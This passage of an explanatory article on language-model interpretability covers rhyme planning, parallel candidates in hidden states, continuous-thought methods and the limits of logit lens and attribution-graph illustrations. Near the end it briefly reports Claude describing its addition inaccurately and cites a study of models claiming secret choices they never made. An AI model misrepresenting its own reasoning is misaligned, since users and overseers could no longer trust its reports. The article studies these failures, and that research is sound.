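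To test whether planning features, such as the one for "accountant", raise the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen changed them while holding all other features constant. Most of the effect disappeared, so it must usually pass through other features, such as ones that promote "an". They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, but argued that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog".

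This is planning by their definition, but it doesn't require pre-caching. Representing "accountant" helps predict the next token, "an", so ordinary training rewards it through the loss at the current position. The small gap in GPT-2 between normal and myopic training is therefore compatible with this kind of planning.

The results did not carry over to Spanish, where no model chose "la" correctly more than 60 percent of the time and few planning features were active. The results were better in Chinese, where nouns need a measure word that suits the noun after it, comparable to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten test sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the intended measure word about 20 percent of the time in the smallest model and up to 52 percent in larger ones.

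### Qwen finds its rhymes late

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but its features showed little sign of a particular ending when it began the second line, which suggested that it mostly improvised. Near the end of that line, features that mark this point became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line. Attention then brought over features for the rhyming sound, such as "-ayed", which raised the scores of words with that sound.

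Weakening the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthening those from another couplet made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so the features cause the later rhyme. To test whether they also shape the rest of the line, Hanna and Ameisen took lines written with and without the change, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to suit the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to reach, but it made no clear difference.

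This is a fair test of whether Qwen builds lines around a sound, but many endings can have the same sound, so the earlier words need little adjustment to fit. In a few couplets, the larger models instead had features for one particular word. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features while the models continued simple stories. Strengthening the feature for "night" made a sentence about seeing a cat end with "in the night", and strengthening the feature for "dream" led to phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10 percent of attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence whose earlier words had changed to fit it.

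### A decodable plan that changes nothing

Ma and Rui compared the token positions where a rhyme can be decoded from the hidden state with the positions where changing the state changes the rhyme. They used 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In many of the models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better there than at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. These results alone don't show that the three models choose the rhyme at the line break, because probing doesn't test whether changing the state there changes the rhyme.

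They then took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied hidden states from one run into the other. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when states were copied at all layers.

| Model | States at the end of the first line's last word | States at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
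| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In tests that replaced one layer at a time, changing the state at "fright" could redirect the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, this effect fell sharply, while the effect of changing the state at the line break rose to 63 percent. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer from the rhyme word to the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying what these heads carried between the two positions gave the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, while copying random heads never did.

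The patching experiment used only five pairs of lines, so its percentages are rough. However, a larger experiment with steering vectors produced the same pattern for the biggest models. Jim Maar and colleagues also found in 2026 that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters rely on the state at the rhyme word. The results agree with Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen, in which the model refers back to the first line when it generates a rhyme.

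Decodable information also had little effect on what models wrote in stories. In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues reported that probes could predict from a prompt's hidden states which animal a model would introduce in its next sentence, and called this planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment, then replaced the states at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time. The model could have worked out its first choice again from the original prompt's earlier tokens, which were still available. Even so, the information the probe read at the last token did not mainly determine the animal.

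### How common is planning?

Hidden states often contain information about the next few tokens, and sometimes about the topic of the next paragraph. Most of this is probably a by-product of predicting the next token well. There is less evidence that this information causes a later word, and how much there is depends on what one counts as evidence. In nearly every model above about 3 billion parameters, changing the state at the rhyme word changes the rhyme. But this may only change which word the model looks up later, which it can do without having chosen an ending. Gemma-3-27B also moves the information to the line break and uses it there. However, Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their result doesn't show whether the model wrote the rest of the line to fit it.

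Backward planning is rarer still. In Qwen3 it usually affects only the word before the planned one, as in "an accountant", and occasionally a short phrase. Of the models discussed here, only Claude 3.5 Haiku has shown it over a longer part of a line.

Within a model family, planning becomes more common with size, but size alone isn't enough. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but showed no effect at the line break. Training may also matter. During pretraining, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so failing to plan leads to only one badly predicted token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. If so, studies of small open models may underestimate how much the leading models plan.

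A stronger test would combine the two rhyme experiments. Researchers could change Gemma-3-27B's hidden state at the line break, let the model write the second line, and remove its last word. They would then give the unfinished line, without the first line, to an unmodified copy of the model, which could predict the ending only from the wording. If the copy chose the new rhyme more often than it did after the original wording, the altered state must have shaped the line. Running the same test on prose and code, with later words picked at random from 2 to 50 tokens ahead, would show how often models plan and how the effect falls with distance. Only the companies that own closed models can run this test on them.

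## Does a hidden state hold several candidates at once?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet about the rabbit, several candidate rhymes were active at the line break. The model may simply have had several words available, or it may have been working out a line for each. A hidden state can hold several candidates in three senses:

- spread of probability: the last state gives several tokens a good chance of coming next
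- coexisting candidates: a researcher can read several candidates from one middle-layer state
- parallel computation: within a single run, the model works out what would follow from each candidate

The softmax at the output gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, though how evenly the probability is spread depends on the text. This doesn't guarantee that a middle-layer state represents several candidate tokens. The state could represent only "somewhere a cat would sit", and the last layers could turn that into separate scores for "mat" and "floor".

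Parallel computation requires still more. Suppose a state is a blend of 60 percent x and 40 percent y. A layer that only multiplied by a matrix M would process both parts without interference:

M(0.6x + 0.4y) = 0.6 Mx + 0.4 My

But normalization, attention weights and neurons' gates don't work this way. Suppose a neuron adds 1 when its input is above 1 and nothing otherwise, and its input is 2 for x and 0 for y. The blend gives an input of 1.2, so the neuron adds 1, just as it would for x alone. A proportional response would be 0.6. When x has only modestly more weight than y, neurons like this can respond as if y were absent. Training might teach a model to keep x and y separate, but the architecture doesn't require it.

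### Several words in one state

Middle-layer states can hold several unrelated words at once, though not many. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at a time across the band, but only one or two within a single layer.

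When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the readout after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Many tokens in a readout can therefore reflect one idea instead of several competing candidates.

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model to concentrate on two things while it copied a sentence. With citrus fruits and farm animals, both ideas appeared at the same token about as often as chance predicts. When one was in the readout's top ten at a token, the other was too 46 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when they measured the second idea in a separate prompt. With citrus fruits and an arithmetic problem, the figures were 9 and 29 percent. The correct result also came near the top of the readout less often, in 72 percent of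 trials instead of 95. Two ideas can apparently coexist at one token, but a calculation tends to displace the other content. The researchers did not test two calculations at once.

Candidate words also appear in an analysis that treats the whole model as a set of matrices. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, took one text at a time and held the normalization divisors, the neurons' gates and the attention weights at the values they had on that text. The model's final vector is then a sum of matrices applied to the input embeddings:

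output vector = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + ... + Jₖxₖ

This reproduced the real output to about one part in a million. Golden then split each matrix into output directions and ranked them by strength. Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most", and the strongest directions for that prompt often decoded to "most" and "one". Some directions in the models tested decoded to words about bridges and the area around the Golden Gate.

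Each matrix can write most strongly along these directions, but how much it writes along them also depends on the input. The equation is exact only for the text that set the gates and attention weights, so it can't show what the model would have computed after "one" instead of "most".

### A blend of two countries

The experiment with blended country names, which helped locate the start of the middle band, tests whether a state can stay undecided. Gurnee and colleagues used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and filled the blank in each with

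(1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

and raised α from 0 to 1. At every layer they measured how far the state had moved from the one for B towards the one for A:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. It changed smoothly with α in early layers and abruptly from about 38 percent of the model's depth. The change in α needed to move the share from 0.1 to 0.9 shrank steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of the depth, so the response sharpened over several layers.

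An average share of 0.5 could mean that every state is halfway between the two countries, or that half the states are at one country and half at the other. To find out which, they examined each sentence's share at the α where the average response favored neither country. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares for the J-space part of the state had two peaks, with most sentences near 0 or 1, while the shares for the rest of the state were often still in between. In later layers both parts had two peaks, so the same blend had become one country in some sentences and the other country in others.

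So the model resolves an ambiguous input into one reading instead of carrying both to the end. This doesn't show whether it also settles on one continuation when several are possible. In ordinary text, the input at each position is exactly one token, so training never rewards a state that is half France and half China. But when a text could continue in two ways, training penalizes a model that puts all its probability on one of them, because the loss is large whenever the other occurs. The experiment also measured only the state at the blended word, and a model could collapse blended inputs while still representing both "mat" and "floor" as possible next tokens.

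Ordinary sentences can also be temporarily ambiguous. After "While the man hunted the deer", the deer may be what he hunted or the subject of the next clause. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) sampled many completions of such prompts and counted how many fit each grammatical reading. It concluded that models can track several readings in parallel. But the counts come from separate runs, so they only estimate how probable each reading is. A hidden state that had not settled the grammar at all could produce the same counts as one that represented both readings.

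### Paths the model did not take

One token can change the rest of an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then replaced each token in turn with other likely tokens and let the model finish many times. For every position, they averaged the final answers, weighted by probability, to get an outcome distribution.

In their illustration, a model asked for the British head of state first writes down the current year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "2024" a probability of 0.6 and "2021" 0.4. After "2024", 90 percent of continuations end with King Charles, and after "2021", 10 percent do. Before the model writes the year, the probability of King Charles is

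0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

If the draw falls on "2021", it drops to 0.10. Bigelow and colleagues found many real jumps like this across seven tasks, some of them at punctuation marks or spaces. On one question, the most likely answer switched abruptly at token 34 from the correct one, Robin Tunney, to a wrong one, Mia Sara. The researchers suggest that jumps in such unexpected places may mean the model settles the outcome as it samples, rather than planning it in advance.

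The outcome distribution summarizes many runs, so no single run has to contain it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether the distribution can still be predicted from a hidden state. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states at the tokens of its answers to ten algebra word problems. At layer 8, the divergence between the predicted and true distributions was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common outcome.

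Much of this information comes from the text. When Gemma 2 2B read the same answers, probes on its states reached 0.19, compared with 0.11 for Llama's. The gap suggests that Llama's states also hold some information about its own tendencies, but Gemma is a smaller model and may represent the problems less well. The probes were also tested on held-out tokens, not held-out problems, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on new problems. And a model could represent how likely each outcome is without working out the path to it.

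Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards other answers. They computed a steering direction from the difference between runs that ended in a given answer and runs that did not, then added it to the hidden states from different tokens onwards. In a problem about the profit on a book, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly often until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never after that. Across four problems, the average correlation between steering success and the target answer's original probability was 0.64 on logarithmic scales. Other answers were still reachable before the runs diverged, but successful steering doesn't show that the hidden state already represented them.

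Some answers have no clear point where the possible continuations diverge. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) looks for a "commitment point" after which uncertainty in the token probabilities no longer helps predict failure. Some failures have no such point, and that uncertainty becomes more informative until the end of the answer.

### Reading what the model is unsure about

The next-token distribution doesn't show whether the uncertainty is about wording or meaning. An even split between "sofa" and "couch" has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as an even split between "guilty" and "innocent", but only the second choice affects the meaning.

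In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) read four kinds of uncertainty from hidden states: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they average the J-lens directions of words expressing doubt and subtract the average for words expressing certainty. They then adjust the four directions to be at right angles to each other. The dot product of a token's hidden state with each direction shows whether that kind of uncertainty is present at that token.

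A test of whether models distinguish the four kinds of uncertainty compared hidden states from closely matched prompts that created one kind without naming it. The J-lens decoded the difference between the states as "ambiguous" and "ambiguity" for ambiguity, and as "cannot" and "unable" for missing information.

The overall score multiplies the hidden state's alignment with the doubt directions at the end of the reasoning by the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the way. On three reasoning models and four benchmarks, it outperformed established confidence measures, including in tests that controlled for reasoning length. Because the score also depends on entropy, the interventions are better evidence for the directions themselves. Pushing hidden states along these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions.

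The alignment part of the score depends only on the balance between the four directions, not on how much of the state lies along them, so it is a poor measure of the amount of doubt at a single token. The readout also shows the type of doubt but not the candidates, so "conflicting evidence" could occur with one tentative answer or three rival ones.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* looks for signs of uncertainty in how the feed-forward blocks' additions accumulate across layers. It describes this path with 11 geometric features, because two runs can reach similar final probabilities by different paths. A path that reverses direction might indicate a change from one candidate to another, but the hidden state could represent them in turn rather than at the same time.

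### Feeding back a blend of tokens

Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, takes the spread of probability that ordinary generation discards and feeds it back as a blend of token embeddings. In the toy example, the next input would be

0.54 × mat + 0.33 × floor + 0.12 × roof + 0.02 × idea

A related method, Coconut, trains the model to take its last hidden state, which the developers call a continuous thought, as its next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) says this is appealing because a continuous thought never commits to one vocabulary entry, so it could represent several possible next steps. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) treats this as established and credits Coconut with showing that one vector can hold several reasoning paths.

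Better accuracy doesn't show that a model follows several paths at once. In *Lapras*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models process six continuous thoughts before answering questions about sensor data. This raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 10.79 points over written reasoning, with 23.9 times fewer generated tokens. The researchers attribute the gain to not having to put sensor signals into words, which would help even a model that follows only one path.

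Soft Thinking often does no better than ordinary generation. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Most likely token | Sampled token | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
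| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 |

They then took nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and compared the model's predictions from the whole blend with its predictions from the top-ranked token alone. The two were almost identical in most cases. Predictions from the second-ranked token alone were often completely different.

This is weak evidence that the model follows only the top token, because most blends contain little else. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that the weights in QwQ-32B's blends had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, close to that of a 95 to 5 split between two tokens. Even a model that followed both tokens in exact proportion would respond to such a blend almost as it does to the top token alone.

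The test with balanced blends is therefore more convincing. Wu and colleagues chose steps where the top two tokens led to different continuations, and weighted them 0.6 and 0.4. They compared the logit lens's top ten tokens for the blend with its top five for each token alone, so the blend's list had room for both sets. In the first two or three layers, the overlap with both sets rose. In later layers, it approached 100 percent for the top token and fell for the second. The model appears to start with both continuations and then drop one, much as it did with the blended countries.

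Adding random noise to the weights raised the scores above those of ordinary sampling. This improvement doesn't require parallel paths, because the noise sometimes gives a different token the largest weight. Zhuang and colleagues' blends also improved benchmark scores, and they included a randomly drawn token.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think pretraining causes the collapse. When they fed Pythia-1B equal blends of randomly chosen tokens, the entropy of the logit lens readout fell sharply in the last layers, but it stayed high in an untrained network. However, this entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model still represents the blended tokens. A period often follows both "Mr" and "Mrs", so a model could represent both titles and still be confident about what comes next. They also question whether blending tokens is useful. Many blends combine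 items such as "(" and "{", which are not alternative lines of reasoning.

### Training models on continuous thoughts

Coconut's developers tested it on puzzles in which a model has to follow a chain of made-up categories. For example, every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and the model has to decide whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. Both "wug" and "zug" are possible next steps, but only "wug" leads to the answer. After each thought, they measured the probability that the model would name each possible next category. The probability was spread over several categories at first and then concentrated on those leading to the answer. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, in which the model explores all branches one level at a time, but they measured only how the output probability was spread.

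In the pretrained models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned with Coconut, removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the readout at the first thought, so the model had apparently computed it while processing the question.

Accuracy depended on the thoughts only in small models trained from scratch. Without the thoughts, the accuracy of one such model, with two layers, fell from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. In the readouts, the correct next step had a higher probability than its wrong neighbors, but theirs was still substantial. Width helped more than depth. With about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model with 768 numbers per state reached 96 percent accuracy, while a 12-layer model with 320 numbers per state reached 72 percent.

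This is good evidence that the states hold several candidates at once and that the model depends on them. It is weaker evidence for a breadth-first search. A wrong neighbor is a category one step from the current one, so probability on it shows uncertainty about the next step. A breadth-first search would also have to compute where each wrong neighbor leads.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, added a control that much of this work lacks. They trained GPT-2 small the same way as Coconut, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. This model showed the same apparent search pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on feeding hidden states back. They also removed the thoughts at test time. CODI, shown in the table, is a related method that trains the thoughts to reproduce the effect of written reasoning.

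| Model | Category puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed learned tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's continuous thoughts appeared to search over several candidates on the puzzles, but the model could solve the puzzles without them. It did need them for arithmetic, where a single thought seldom decoded to two or more intermediate results.

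Continuous thoughts can carry intermediate results along a single path. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model to multiply a running number by each new input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the running number goes from 3 to 13 to 16. On problems this short, the logit lens recovered the middle value at all six thoughts. When they changed the second input, restoring the original state at the first thought brought back the correct answer in about 80 percent of cases. But with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. A model that can't keep every step of one path readable seems unlikely to develop several paths in full, though this one had only three layers.

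Training on several valid written solutions to the same question doesn't seem to help either. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from it.

### What would show parallel computation

A convincing test has to look for the consequences of the candidates, because the candidates themselves can coexist without the model doing anything with them. Suppose a researcher blends "4" and "7" with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and follows the blend with "+ 9 =". A model that keeps only the leading number will arrive at 13. One that treats the blend as a number in between might give 14. Only a model that processes both will arrive at 13 and 16, neither of which was in the input. If it processes them in proportion, its output should satisfy

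p(blend) = 0.6 × p(4) + 0.4 × p(7)

where p(4) is the output distribution when the input is "4" alone. This should hold for balanced weights as well as lopsided ones.

The researcher would also have to check individual runs, since averages don't show whether 13 and 16 are readable in the same run. If each is readable in half the runs, the average readout is the same whether they always appear together (both readable in 50 percent of runs), are independent (25 percent) or exclude each other (none).

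Interventions would then show whether the two calculations are separate. If they are, replacing "4" with "5" inside the state should change 13 to 14 and leave 16 unchanged. If the rest of the prompt calls for the larger result, changing 16 should change the answer.

Ordinary text doesn't produce a blend of candidates, so the test needs a passage with two likely next tokens that lead to different facts, neither stated in the passage. The researcher would look for both facts in the hidden state before sampling, using a lens that doesn't anticipate later computation. After sampling, later positions can still attend to the state that held the candidate that wasn't chosen. If the model later corrects itself to that candidate, changing the fact stored in that state should change the correction. If the correction stays the same, the model probably worked out that continuation only when it needed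 it.

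## Do worked illustrations show what a model computes?

Explanations of hidden states usually rely on a worked illustration, such as a grid of candidate words with a column for each layer. The author may have invented the words, taken them from a real run of the model or from a simplified copy of it, or prompted the model to describe its own computation. These illustrations can look alike but support very different conclusions.

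### Invented examples

The toy model with "mat", "floor", "roof" and "idea" is invented. Its arithmetic is correct, but its numbers don't come from a real model, so the probability of 0.54 for "mat" doesn't show how confident a real model would be.

A worked illustration can demonstrate anything that follows from the formulas alone. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged in both the toy model and GPT-2, because the proof holds for any logits. One invented case can also refute a general claim. The logit lens gave "floor" a probability of 0.56 under three different accounts of the last layer, so we can't always distinguish such accounts from a readout alone.

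An invented example can't show what is typical. "Mat" overtook "floor" in the last layer only because the numbers were chosen that way, and a real model might rank "mat" first twenty layers earlier. Using only three numbers and four tokens can also mislead readers into thinking that each number has a meaning and that the model scores only a short list of words.

Research papers use invented examples too. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows logit lens readouts as a grid of words. Its method diagram lists predictions for several layers that the caption calls illustrative, while other figures show real grids from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 70B. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes both invented and real examples. Its first two figures are stylized drawings of experiments and findings, and the third shows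 J-lens readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six prompts. A reader who sees one of these drawings without its caption could easily mistake it for a measurement.

### What non-experts learned from PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues tested their tool, PatchLens, in a study of 61 people with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer, then gave everyone the same 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

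| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The test scores don't show which tool taught more. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more. PatchLens users rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of nine topics, while the other group did so on one. Readable words may make people overconfident, but Lincroft and colleagues did not test the topic-level gaps statistically. The questions covered text generation in general, and none were about what a cell in the grid means, so the study can't show whether people mistake a readout for what the model actually computes.

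An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students gives some idea of how newcomers interpret real readouts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in the intermediate readouts, but the top prediction at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was right to be unsure how to generalize from this, because one prompt isn't enough to tell a stereotype in the model from a quirk of the lens or the wording.

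### Readouts from real runs

A readout table from a real run uses real hidden states, but each cell shows what the output would be if the remaining layers were skipped or replaced. The logit lens skips them, and the J-lens replaces them with their average effect on other texts, so neither shows what those layers did in this run.

The choice of lens can decide which view a table seems to support. *J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The J-lens already shows "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, then shows "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. An author could accurately print the logit lens results to illustrate the running-guess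 view, or the J-lens results to illustrate the view that middle layers hold concepts.

A grid of top tokens doesn't show how probable each one is, so an improbable top token looks the same as a probable one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied the J-lens at layer 23 to worked-out additions. Just before a carried 1, the top token was "carry", with a probability of only 0.074, while the "1" that was due next ranked 82nd, with a probability of 0.00056. Just before a result, the top token was the correct "9", with a probability of 0.848.

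The top token can also be a sensible number that doesn't come next. Before the result in "6+8+1=15", the J-lens gave 14 more probability than 15 for every version of the model in the study. Since 6+8=14, this may be a step in the calculation. A caption calling 14 the model's current guess at the answer would claim more than the readout shows.

An illustration also depends on the model and layers chosen. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the strength of the known next word changed sharply between the second-to-last hidden state and the last. A table that stopped one layer early would miss that change. The PatchLens grid fits 8 to 12 layers on a screen, while Llama 3.1 405B has 126, so illustrations of large models have to leave some layers out.

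Authors also choose prompts that give readable results. Lincroft and colleagues note that the logit lens works best when the next token is a single predictable word, which rules out most naturally written text. If the prompt ends at a sentence boundary, the lens shows punctuation, and if the answer has several tokens, it shows a fragment. Even a trailing space in the prompt can change the result. This probably helps explain why capitals and landmarks are so common in published examples.

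An intervention makes such an illustration more informative, but the result is easy to overinterpret. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top-ranked token for the layer-20 state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" was "France", and "Paris" was third. Lincroft and colleagues copied that state to the last token of "Colosseum" in the matching sentence, and the output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". They write that such a patch shows the output depended on the tokens the user had read in the cell. But the patch replaces the whole state, so something else in it may have changed the output, and the readable words may have been a by-product.

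### The simplified copy behind an attribution graph

Attribution graphs try to show how one representation leads to another, which a grid of words doesn't show. They trace which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its couplet about the rabbit. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

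The researchers first train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. It replaces their neurons with features, only a small share of which are active on any token. The one for Haiku had 30 million features in all. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's block and every later one:

imitated output of block L = sum of what active features in layers up to L write there

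Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

squared difference from the real outputs + penalty on active features

Replacing the real blocks with the imitation gives an imperfect copy of the model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best copy's top token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the copy would probably do better on easier tokens.

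To study one prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the imitation missed. They also hold the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then reproduces the original output exactly, but that isn't evidence that its features are right. Suppose a real block raises the score of "Austin" by 10 and the features account for only 7, so the error node supplies the other 3. If the features accounted for only 1, the error node would supply 9, and the total would still be exact. The error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't explain how their values arise.

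With the attention weights and divisors fixed, the connections between features are linear:

strength of a connection = activity of the source feature × a weight fixed for this prompt

The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential parts of the graph. By default, this cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the behavior that the graph explains. They then group the remaining features by hand and label the groups. The published diagram summarizes this reduced graph in a handful of boxes and arrows, and the graph itself describes a corrected copy of the model.

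Because attention is held fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to a word, only that information moved from that word to another. When Haiku gave the opposite of a French word, one crucial step seemed to work by changing which words the attention heads attended to. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their method.

### How researchers chose the cases

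Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published success cases a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. In the poetry study, they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder lacked the right features.

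The method succeeds on only a quarter of prompts, which is too few for the case studies to show how models usually work. Those may mostly be prompts where the computation is unusually simple or its steps match ideas that people have names for. Even in the successful cases, the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does, and Anthropic says some of the mechanisms they show may be artifacts of the tools. A case study can still establish that a model used a certain mechanism at least once.

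The prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas has the most direct support. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then changed the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento". The resulting outputs are better evidence than the graph because they come from the real model. However, some of the feature changes were unnaturally strong, especially when the replacement was not a US state.

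The shortcut is less certain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps and still match the toy model's behavior. This can happen because a feature in an early layer can write directly to much later layers. If "Dallas" always leads to "Texas" and then to "Austin", an early feature can write "Austin" directly, which avoids the penalty for an active "Texas" feature. Some of the apparent shortcut in Haiku could therefore come from the transcoder, although nobody has shown that it does. The "Texas" step is harder to explain this way, because the transcoder's bias tends to remove steps.

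The same work found early signs of the problem in real language models. Transcoders that write to only one layer sometimes implied a very different mechanism for the same behavior than cross-layer transcoders did. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe, so outside researchers can check for such disagreements.

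### How Claude explained 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, which it correctly answered with 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using features that act like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

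When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, its output gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The part about 6 and 9 roughly matches the path for the last digit. But the graph contained no carrying step, and the explanation left out the estimate. They suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process.

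The comparison depends on the graph, which could be incomplete, but separate evidence indicates that Haiku uses the addition-table features. They were also active when Haiku had to complete the year in a journal citation by adding two numbers ending in 6 and 9. Replacing them with features for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the table.

Asking a model afterwards which other tokens it considered is also unreliable, because its answer may not reflect what it computed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model claims to have picked a secret number and later has to reveal it. If the software always takes the most likely token until the final question and samples only the final answer, every game reaches that question with identical hidden states. If the model reveals 7 in one game and 12 in another,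 it can't have settled on either number beforehand. Similarly, a model that has written "floor" might name "mat" as its second choice because "mat" fits the sentence, regardless of the probability it gave "mat" when it wrote "floor".

### Can models report their own token probabilities?

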